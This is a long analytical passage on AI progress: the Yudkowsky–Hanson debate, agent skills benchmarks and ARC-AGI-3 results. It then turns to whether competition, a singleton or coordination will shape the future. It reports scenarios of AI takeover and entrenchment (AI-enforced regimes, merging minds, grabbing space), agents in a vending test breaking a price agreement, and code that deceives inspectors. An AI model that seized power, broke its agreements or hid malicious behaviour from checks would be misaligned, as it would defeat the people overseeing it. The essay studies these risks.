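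Recent reasoning models learn both from human text and by trial and error. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to solve mathematics problems by trial and error, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way, but R1-Zero started from a model already trained on a vast amount of human text.

Progress in AI is hard to divide between computing power and better methods. If developers use four times as much computing power each year, and better methods get three times as much out of each unit, the combined effect is like a twelvefold increase in computing power. On a logarithmic scale, computing power accounts for 56 percent of that increase and methods for 44 percent. But if some of the methods help only very large models, they do little without the computing power, and these percentages mean little.

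### Scoring the debate

In 2023 a reader went through about 700 pages of the debate and scored its predictions. Yudkowsky was more accurate about Cyc, which Hanson had called promising and language models have since surpassed at almost everything. He was also right to expect AI before brain emulations.

Hanson won on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as clever as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. But progress since 2012 has depended on huge increases in computing power, and even AI companies known for using little computing power have machines that would have been the world's most powerful supercomputers in 2008. Hanson also won on whether AI designs would become standard and improvements would spread between them. The reader left the importance of human knowledge undecided and put Hanson slightly ahead overall.

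Other readers disputed almost every part of this. One would have given Hanson the point about human knowledge, since the most useful systems mostly imitate people, and Yudkowsky the point about sharing knowledge, since companies usually train each new model from scratch and discard the old one. Another recalled that Hanson had expected intelligence to need a lot of custom engineering for different skills. If that were right, a single network trained on everything should hardly have worked.

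One reader proposed a thought experiment about computing power. Researchers given modern chips in 2008 might have gone on to invent the transformer. But if they had been given the papers describing it instead, they might have got a long way with the computers they had, and would have had a reason to build better ones. Nobody can run this experiment, but it shows why ideas still matter when computing power is scarce.

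Even the claim about simple designs is hard to judge. Yudkowsky remembered arguing in the debate that humans can design cars despite having no special brain region for it, but a reader who searched the text couldn't find this argument. People still disagree 15 years later about who was right, so the predictions were probably too vague to settle much, and controlled experiments are more useful.

### Better models or better instructions?

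Developers can give the same written knowledge to AI models of different ability. They call a package of such knowledge a *skill*, which is a folder of plain-language instructions, sometimes with scripts or templates, that an agent can open when it needs them.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks, such as analysing laboratory data and detecting intruders on a computer network. It used 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its files and carries out its actions. People wrote the skills independently of the tasks so that the skills would not contain the answers. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. The gain was 29 percentage points in natural science but only 12 in software engineering and 10 in mathematics, where models are already trained on most of the usual methods.

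Skills helped some weaker models narrow the gap with stronger ones. Under the same harness, GPT-5.5 passed 51.5 percent of tasks without skills and 67.3 percent with them, while GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from 32.7 percent to 58.4. The gap between the two shrank from 18.8 points to 8.9. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model, gained only 4 points, and its gap with GPT-5.5 grew from about 36 points to 47. An agent apparently needs some ability before it can use what others know.

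These skills were also better than what an agent would usually find. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most evidence for skills comes from tests in which someone has already picked the right one. In *Not All Skills Help* (2026), an unsorted library lowered GPT-5.1's success on one set of tasks from 52.5 to 49.9 percent. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, cites an average gain of only 1.2 percent from public software-engineering skills. Li and colleagues found that short and medium-length skills added about 20 points, while the most exhaustive ones added less than one. Lenat's principle that knowing more helps us learn more seems to hold only if the learner can find the relevant part.

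The software around a model can supply both tools and knowledge, so the effect of better tools can be mistaken for the effect of better knowledge. *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) measured the two separately on creative tasks such as building 3D scenes and websites. Agents with neither skills nor a commercial harness averaged 45.0 percent. Two commercial harnesses raised this to about 50 percent, and skills raised it to 56.8 percent, so knowledge helped more than the harnesses on these tasks.

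Ability mattered more in a study of robots. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, had AI models write programs for simulated robot arms that hung up tools, packed syringes and plugged in cables. Every model received the same library, including skills written by experts for these tasks. The models then revised their programs twice after seeing what went wrong. Four of them started almost level:

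| Model | Success at first | Success after two revisions | New code in the first program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (highest effort tested) | 45 percent | 74 percent | 24 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 percent | 64 percent | 12 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43 percent | 48 percent | 4 to 7 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 percent | 46 percent | 4 to 7 percent |

Across all the models, final success rates ranged from 44 to 81 percent, compared with 82 percent for human-written programs. Chen and colleagues conclude that weaker models stay within the limits of expert skills, while stronger models build on them. The models that improved most had written more new code at the start, although this is only a correlation.

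How people presented the evidence also made a large difference. Opus 5 reached 25 percent when it received only the final outcome of each attempt, and 52 percent when it received the result of each meaningful step. With only the outcomes, it kept correcting the arm's final reach in the tool-hanging task, although the mistake was an earlier wrong estimate of where the wrench's ring was. Step-by-step reports exposed this mistake, and success on that task rose from 7 to 90 percent.

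*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared changing an agent's model with improving its memory. The agents entered machine-learning competitions, scored on a scale where 100 is the score needed for a gold medal. With a basic memory that dropped the oldest attempts, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 70.5, gpt-6-luna 86.1 and gpt-6-sol 93.2. The best memory method kept a short summary of every attempt and let the agent reopen any of them. It added 5.6 points for the weakest model and 1.5 for the strongest, far less than the 22.7 points gained by switching from the weakest model to the strongest.

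But Yudkowsky can't credit all of this to architecture. These models differ much less in basic design than in their training, and a trained model already contains a great deal of human knowledge, so experiments that swap models change content and ability together. They show that a better model usually helps more than better notes, but they don't show where the better model's ability came from.

Yudkowsky was right that a simple general design could learn almost anything and that entering facts by hand was a dead end. Hanson was right that the most general systems would need big chunks of human knowledge. Neither predicted that one simple design would absorb most of that knowledge at once.

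### Knowledge that agents make for themselves

If agents can write good skills themselves, they have less need to buy or inherit them, but at first they seem bad at it. When Li and colleagues had three agents write their own skills before starting work, the agents did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills. Sometimes an agent never opened the skills it had written, or the skills stated errors as fact.

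Agents can write more useful skills with practice. In *Evolve Where It Matters*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents revise a skill up to five times after failing a task. GPT-5.5 solved 88 of 207 tasks without skills, 90 with its first drafts and 143 after revision. Some of the gain came from having more attempts, since the agents revised each skill on the same task that measured success. But agents using an earlier revision method had the same number of attempts and solved only 124 tasks, so the quality of the revisions also mattered.

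Stronger models also seem better at storing what they learn in a form they can use. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex built a compact library of skills and used it often, while the older GPT-4o collected more skills but used them less.

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning with almost no help from earlier knowledge. An agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games and has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard set-up discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and, in long games, its earliest moves as well. An adapted set-up kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The best scores were:

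| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3 percent | 38.3 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 percent | 99.9 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 percent | 100 percent |

The first row comes from the public practice games and GPT-6 Astra's from games that developers can't see, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Comparing the columns is more informative. The adapted set-up gave the models their own earlier thoughts but no information about the games. Accumulated content therefore mattered a great deal, as Lenat would have expected, but the agents accumulated it themselves within a single game. Hanson's argument depends on content that takes too many resources for an agent to gather alone.

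GPT-6 Astra also gathered it efficiently. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote its own maze solver, then added programs to handle combat and moving guards. Hanson had expected AIs to get specialised tools like these from other developers.

While playing games, GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a compact code of its own, recording where objects were and which moves to make next. The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols as well as neural networks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) welcomes the notes as vindication but asks how robust the ability is. The games are small and behave the same way every time, so success at them is weak evidence about slow work such as drug trials. In that work, even an AI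 that learns fast may need other people's records.

### Can AIs share what they learn?

Yudkowsky predicted that two AIs would in effect think in different languages, making their knowledge hard to trade. This is still partly true inside the networks. Developers can average the internal numbers of two models to get one that combines their skills, but usually only if both began as copies of the same trained model. Two companies that train from scratch can't merge their models this way. Researchers have connected separately trained networks, such as one for images and one for language, but this takes extra training.

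AIs mostly get around the problem by using human language. A skill is a text file, so any model that reads well can use it. Li and colleagues counted about two million skills, including some duplicates, and the total grew by more than 33,000 on one day in April 2026. Hanson expected shared standards to make such trade possible, though he probably didn't expect plain English to be one of them.

A developer can also train one model on another's answers, a method called *distillation*. By 2023 hobbyists were using text from GPT-4 to train versions of Meta's much smaller LLaMA models, without access to GPT-4's internals. A small model trained this way may not acquire all the ability that produced the answers. Open-weight models make ability even easier to share, because they contain the complete result of someone else's training.

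Sharing has gone largely as Hanson predicted. Agents can share procedures well as text, but *Dynamic Agent Skills* notes that a skill that helps one agent can make another worse. The robot study shows a similar limit, because models with identical libraries performed very differently.

### How far behind are the followers?

The ARC contests give a rough measure of the gap between leaders and followers. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 round that ended in June 2026 with a small open-source language model that played by writing and running Python code (ARC Prize, 2026). By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was still only 7.8 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in early September. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs had won the final contest with 72.56 percent, using software that anyone can download and run offline.

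On this test, a free system passed the leader's standard score in about three months but remained well below the leader's adapted score. On the older ARC-AGI-2, the best contest score rose from 24 to 91 percent in a year. These figures probably make followers look closer to the leader than they are, because contest teams design their systems for one kind of puzzle, and those systems were tested on different hidden games. Many of them might do badly at ordinary office work.

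A short lead can also look large in test scores. OpenAI's official score rose by 55 points in about five weeks. A rival three months behind would then have seemed hopelessly outclassed, yet an open system matched the result by the end of the year. Scores can jump like this even when the underlying ability grows steadily, because an agent that almost understands a game may still score close to zero.

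The leading model also changes with the task. GPT-6 Astra nearly cleared ARC-AGI-3 but improved by only 5 points in the robot study, where Opus 5 gained 29 or more at its higher effort settings. If one company's models had acquired the general insight that Yudkowsky described, we might expect them to lead on almost every task.

Yudkowsky has since accepted part of this. He said that progress through sheer computing power made it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at interesting levels below superintelligence. He still thought capability could rise very fast without any self-improvement. The evidence so far doesn't rule out such a rise, and a three-month gap would no longer be safe if three months of progress became decisive.

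### Who captures the gains?

Free knowledge can still benefit some companies more than others. In *SkillsBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without skills scored only 1 or 2 points higher in their makers' own harnesses than in the open-source harness OpenHands. With skills, the gap was about 8 points. Anyone can write a skill, but a company that controls both the model and the harness may get more out of it. GPT-5.5 with skills scored about the same in OpenAI's harness as in OpenHands, though, so this isn't a general rule.

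Companies can also sell the use of a model without revealing how it works. The adapted set-up for ARC-AGI-3 preserves reasoning that outsiders can't read. A customer gets the better result, but a rival that wants to train on the reasoning sees only the moves and any notes the model shows.

Hardware can also limit who is able to use a published method. In 2017 Yudkowsky observed that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, this would be because Google had chips that others couldn't buy, or because DeepMind's staff knew how to make existing ideas work. DeepMind had published the method, but a rival without the chips or the staff couldn't do much with it. Chen and colleagues spent an estimated \$70,000 on computing and another \$36,500 on running the AI models for a single robotics study. A well-funded laboratory can easily afford such experiments, but most people couldn't, even with a free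 library of robot skills.

So far no company has turned a lead in AI into control over the others. This fits Hanson's picture better than Yudkowsky's. But researchers have mostly measured test scores, not profits or power, so the evidence on who gains is much thinner than the evidence on ability or sharing. Followers have also depended on leaders to publish papers, release models or sell access to them. A company that kept its best model for its own use would give its rivals much less to copy.

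## What could stop competition from deciding the future?

If no AI or company pulls far ahead of the rest, many agents will go on competing, and competition may determine which values last. Assadi considers three safeguards against this. A world government could ban practices that help competitors win but that nobody wants. Without one, independent powers could agree to hold back together. If they can't agree, defence might still become so much easier than attack that a group could ignore its competitors and keep what it has.

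### Three safeguards

A world government could form by consent or by conquest. Today's international bodies can offer or withhold help, but they can rarely force a country to do anything. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and refuses to help those it finds trying to build weapons. Assadi thinks a new religion or ideology might go much further. Someone in the year 600 wondering who would rule the Middle East and North Africa would probably have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

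Conquest might follow if one country suddenly grew much faster than the others. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 percent to, say, 95 percent, but that figure seems too high. Britain's economy became about 17 times larger relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative gain would take a country from 15 percent to about 75 percent.

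Even that might not be enough, because nuclear weapons let poor countries deter rich ones. But a country that learned to block nuclear missiles before anyone else might conquer the others without being much richer.

Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, as an example of coordination without a government. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered places, far enough apart that boats didn't interfere. They drew lots for starting places and moved along by one place each day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. They policed the system themselves. This was easier than policing the filters in Alexander's lake, because a fisher who found another boat in his place knew at once who had cheated him. A fish farmer who switches off a filter costs each neighbour only a dollar, and the neighbours may never find out who did it.

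Assadi's example of strong defence is the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from most good land on the continents, but they couldn't reach the most remote islands until ships improved. Until then, the islanders could keep living as hunter-gatherers, even though they would have lost a contest with farmers for territory.

### How likely is an unchosen future?

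Assadi combines the three safeguards into a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future, one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen:

$$P(E)\ \ge\ P(\text{no }G)\times P(\text{no }C\mid\text{no }G)\times P(\text{no }D\mid\text{no }G\text{ and no }C).$$

Here $E$ is an evolutionary future, $G$ a world government, $C$ strong coordination and $D$ a strong advantage for defence. Someone who gives each safeguard a 50 percent chance gets a bound of 12.5 percent. To get below 1 percent, they would need to be about 78.5 percent confident in each safeguard, or 99 percent confident in just one. Assadi offers no estimates of his own, but wants to show that dismissing the possibility of an evolutionary future requires quite confident beliefs about the future.

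The conditions in the formula make such confidence harder to justify. Someone who thinks each safeguard is 80 percent likely gets a bound of 0.8 percent. But if no world government forms because countries can't trust each other's promises, treaties may fail for the same reason. If this lowers the chance of strong coordination to 40 percent, the bound triples to 2.4 percent.

The true chance could be higher than the bound, because a safeguard might exist and still not work. A world government might let competition continue, or it might collapse. A government that lasted a million years would cover only a thousandth of the next billion years. The formula also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out or loses power to an uncontrolled AI first. Assadi allows for this by multiplying the result by the chance that neither happens.

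The bound also rests on the premise that competition must decide the future if all three safeguards are missing. Assadi finds it hard to see how else things could go, but competition might push in a direction people like, as it did with airline safety. Random drift in values might matter more than selection, or selection might be too slow to matter, since agents that spend only 1 percent of their earnings on music lose ground very gradually. But that last possibility requires secure property, which would be hard to maintain without any of the safeguards.

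Anyone who doubts that competition would decide the future in such a world can multiply the 12.5 percent bound by the chance that it would. If that chance is 60 percent, the bound becomes 7.5 percent. This is still too high to ignore, though an evolutionary future need not be bad.

### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom asks what people could do if competition would otherwise eliminate eudaemonic agents, his term for agents that stay conscious and do some things for their own sake. Preventing their rivals from arising wouldn't work, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if it benefited them. Prevention would require removing those people from the population, and he sees no ethical way to do that.

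Bostrom proposes changing which kinds of agents are fit. A society could ban mindless outsourcing, in which minds hire unconscious modules to do their thinking, but it would lose the benefits. He prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. People would then outsource only the tasks where it helps most, and the government could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive.

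The model of two groups with different growth rates gives an idea of how high that is. Suppose outsourcers reinvest everything, while eudaemonic agents hold a share $s$ of all wealth and spend a fraction $c$ of their earnings on things like music. The government taxes the outsourcers' earnings at a rate $\tau$ and gives the money to the eudaemonic agents, who reinvest it. Both groups grow equally fast if

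$$1-\tau=1-c+\tau\,\frac{1-s}{s},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \tau=cs.$$

If eudaemonic agents own half of all wealth and spend a tenth of their earnings, a 5 percent tax is enough to keep their share steady.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who value such lives would pay for them without a tax: property may not be secure, eudaemonic agents' values may change, and each agent may leave the cost to others. Even perfect property rights wouldn't cover unclaimed space. Agents can also have a strong incentive to leave the cost to others. Suppose a million agents would each pay \$1,000 to make sure that good lives continue, but each one's contribution raises the chance by only one in a million. Contributing is then worth a tenth of a cent to each of them.

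Bostrom argues that only a singleton could solve the problem permanently. Suppose one country imposes the 5 percent tax and grows at 9.5 percent a year, while a rival full of outsourcers grows at 10 percent. After 500 years, the first country will be only about a tenth as rich as the second. The tax has stopped selection among agents, but selection among countries has taken its place. A country that expects this may scrap the subsidy long before it falls behind.

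This is less drastic than it sounds, because Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. If both countries agreed by treaty to impose the tax, neither would fall behind. Assadi would probably call such a treaty strong coordination, though he admits the boundary is fuzzy. For example, he isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789.

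A singleton that settled space would also have to control colonies it could barely talk to. Bostrom suggests giving every colony ship a basic desire to obey the law and to pass that desire on, with stricter checks as technology improves. The risk of losing the desire would have to fall quickly from one colony to the next. If each new colony has a 1 percent chance of losing it, a line of 500 colonies has less than a 1 percent chance of keeping it throughout. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves with each new colony, the chance of keeping it throughout stays at about 98 percent, however long the line.

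### The case against a single power

The same methods could make a bad government permanent. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a ruling power could train an AI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and army, and store copies of the AI in many places. If later versions changed as they learned, the government could reload the original to check them. It could also design new citizens to approve of its rule, and would then not need to watch them.

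A government that lets its economy and science decay normally loses ground to competitors. In a passage Assadi quotes, the economist Bryan Caplan points out that a totalitarian world government could stagnate "without falling behind". Stagnation might even protect it, because officials can block all change more easily than they can judge which changes are dangerous.

Hanson has long worried that a world government would decay over time. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he adds that a competent one could be worse. Under futarchy, a system he has proposed, people choose goals and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy with the goals of preserving itself and pleasing its residents might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, even while its comfortable population shrank towards extinction.

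Hanson also doubts that humanity can unite without losing the ability to correct itself. In *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, he observes that policies around the world already converge without a world government, because the elites who set them share a culture. He expects cultural drift to weaken this shared culture until other cultures replace it. If so, a united humanity may not last long enough to reach the future it chooses.

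Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that no singleton could be stable. Groups hold together mainly when they face outside threats, so a power that had defeated every rival would split into factions, much as armies, industries and cities within one country compete for resources even when they share ultimate values. Its values would also go out of date as it changed the world. The essay adds that results in mathematical logic, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, prevent any sufficiently powerful reasoning system from fully modelling its own consequences, so no AI could be certain of keeping its values.

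The argument about factions is better than the mathematical one. An AI can give copies of itself the same goals, but copies with different jobs may still develop different goals. The mathematical argument only rules out a complete guarantee. A bank can't prove that its staff will never steal, but it can make large thefts rare. A tyranny might eventually collapse, but that is little comfort if it lasts for ten thousand years first.

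A singleton could reduce these risks by doing very little. Bostrom imagines one that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. A singleton could also keep a variety of societies within its borders, so that each could learn from the others. But its builders would have to limit its power before they knew how it would use that power.

### Could AI agents keep their promises?

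Coordination would be more attractive than a world government if AI made agreements easier to reach and enforce. Assadi relies on a standard account of why even rational countries go to war. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins, and the first has a 60 percent chance of winning. The first can expect 50 from a war and the second 30, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives the first between 50 and 70. But if the first believes its chance is 85 percent, it will hold out for at least 75, and the second will fight rather than concede more than 70.

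The first country might be confident for a good reason, such as a secret weapon, but it can't prove this without helping its opponent prepare. Assadi mentions cryptographic methods that might one day let a country prove one fact about its forces without revealing anything else. AIs might also be able to show each other how determined they are, which human leaders find hard to prove.

Even if both countries agree on the odds, they may not trust each other to keep a deal. Once the first country has 60 percent of the territory, it is stronger and may demand the rest. One solution is escrow, in which both sides hand over money in advance and lose it if they cheat. If cheating is worth $G$ and the chance of getting caught is $p$, the deposit $D$ must satisfy

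$$pD\ \ge\ G.$$

When cheating is worth \$10 billion and inspectors catch half of all cheats, a deposit of \$20 billion is enough to deter it. If they catch only a tenth, the deposit must be \$100 billion. Escrow also needs a holder whom neither side can bully. Software could hold the money, but Assadi notes that people currently use such services mainly for ransomware and other crimes.

AIs might also be able to inspect each other's code, which in theory can reliably lead them to cooperate. Suppose two simple programs each search for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both will find the proof, given enough time to search. But nobody can prove anything like this about a large neural network. Assadi points out that an AI's internal numbers may be no clearer to other AIs, or to itself, than our brains are to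 us. Two AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to read, but each would still have to check that the other was really running the code it had shown.

Rivals could also jointly build a machine that enforces their agreement. Forethought suggests that two countries could sign a treaty and align all their military and police AIs with it. *AI 2027*, a forecast told as a story, imagines American and Chinese AIs designing a new AI whose first duty is to enforce the treaty between them. Both proposals require each side to verify the shared AIs' goals, which would take much better tools for understanding neural networks.

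The Underhanded C Contest shows how difficult this could be. Entrants write code that looks innocent to expert readers but does something malicious. The 2015 contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, was set in a scenario where two countries inspect each other's nuclear disarmament. The program had to compare an object with a trusted reference and report only "yes" or "no", so that inspectors could recognise a warhead without learning how it worked. The winning program secretly changed how much of the data it compared, so an object containing very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then take credit for dismantling fakes and keep its real weapons.

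Assadi says a colleague commented that the trick might have failed in a programming language designed for mathematical verification. Even so, people can misunderstand what has been proved about a verified program. AI will probably help inspectors find such tricks and help cheats invent them. Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that openness will win.

Recent experiments suggest that AI agents find it easier to reach an agreement than to keep it. In the vending test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Fast communication doesn't guarantee coordination either, since the agents that Paliskara and colleagues studied often acted before reading their messages. The agents in these experiments had no escrow or shared enforcer, so the results don't show how well either would work.

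Agreements may also become easier if everyone gets much richer. A person with a billion dollars usually has less reason to risk it for a second billion than a poor person has to risk a little for a lot. But Assadi notes that this is a fact about today's human psychology. An AI that wants as many copies of itself as possible might value its last billion dollars as much as its first.

### Would rivals unite against a leader?

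Even without a general agreement, weaker AIs could join forces against any AI that became too strong. Millidge compares this to multiplayer strategy games, in which the largest empire tends to grow fastest until the other players see the danger and attack it together. After several rounds of shifting alliances, the players often settle into two blocs of nearly equal strength. Rulers in the past were slower to unite, partly because messages took weeks to arrive, but AIs could negotiate in seconds.

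Such coalitions preserve diversity as long as members can change sides. If one AI holds 40 percent of all power and six others hold 10 percent each, at least five of the six must unite to outweigh the leader. The leader needs only two allies to outweigh everyone else, but potential allies have good reason to refuse because the leader could turn on them after winning.

But if the leader could bind itself permanently to share its gains, the two might accept, and the alliance would become a singleton. The same technology would let the six weaker AIs bind themselves to refuse such offers. Better commitment technology could therefore preserve a balance of power or end it, depending on who uses it first.

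Millidge also thinks AIs could avoid a permanent standoff, because real AIs can want things other than power over each other and space contains a great deal of unclaimed matter and energy. They could agree to divide that matter and energy according to their current power, and save the resources they would have used to fight. Many different values could survive such a deal, but agents with little power when it was made would get little of the universe.

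### What if minds merge?

Millidge thinks AIs might go further and combine into larger minds, much as single cells once combined into animals. Human empires stop growing partly because rulers rely on generals who want the throne and officials who keep the taxes. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it, so it might grow much larger before its parts stopped cooperating. It would need defences against something like cancer, in which some of its parts copy themselves at the expense of the rest.

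No AI would willingly join unless the larger mind cared about some of the same things. But a say in the larger mind's goals may not be enough. Suppose an AI that wants paper clips merges with one that wants staplers, and their goals get weights of 60 and 40 percent. Let $x$ be the fraction of all steel that goes into paper clips. If each AI values every extra ton equally, the merged mind tries to maximise

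$$0.6\,x+0.4\,(1-x),$$

which is largest when all the steel goes into paper clips. If each AI instead values extra steel less the more it already has, the merged mind might maximise

$$0.6\ln x+0.4\ln(1-x),$$

which is largest when 60 percent goes into paper clips and 40 percent into staplers. An AI that never gets tired of staplers would do better to demand a guaranteed share of the steel.

Diversity is also safer if AIs that merge can separate again. Millidge gives the example of slime moulds, whose cells live separately, gather to reproduce and then disperse. AIs might likewise merge for one project and separate afterwards. But if each merger makes the larger mind harder to refuse, the remaining AIs will eventually have to join, leaving a singleton.

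Distance would limit how well such a mind could coordinate its parts. Even at the speed of light, a message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star system, and a reply takes just as long. Distant parts would therefore have to make most decisions alone, and the mind could spread only as far as it could trust its successors to keep its values.

### Would space favour defence?

Distance could also protect independent groups from each other. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever first receives them could hold them indefinitely. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies too far apart to affect each other.

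Before then, a group's safety depends on how much it owns. If attackers need ten times as many resources as defenders, a group with 10 percent of all resources can resist all the others combined, but a group with 5 percent can't. In the two-group model, agents that start with half of all wealth and spend a tenth of their earnings on music would fall below the safe level after roughly ten-billionfold growth. To stay safe, they would have to cut their spending before that point or find allies.

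Strong defences would make a cruel ruler's star system as hard to invade as a kind one's. They would also make the first division of space extremely important. Millidge warns that an AI able to stop its rivals from launching probes could end up with nearly everything, even if the rivals survived on Earth. The proposals in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* include making better decisions about governing space, preventing democracies from becoming autocratic, making it harder for existing autocracies to entrench themselves with AI, and keeping those autocracies from dominating the world afterwards.

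Any arrangement that stops competition on Earth might be temporary. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that even a power ruling all of Earth's civilisation would meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. It would then have to compete or make agreements with them, or defend itself against them.
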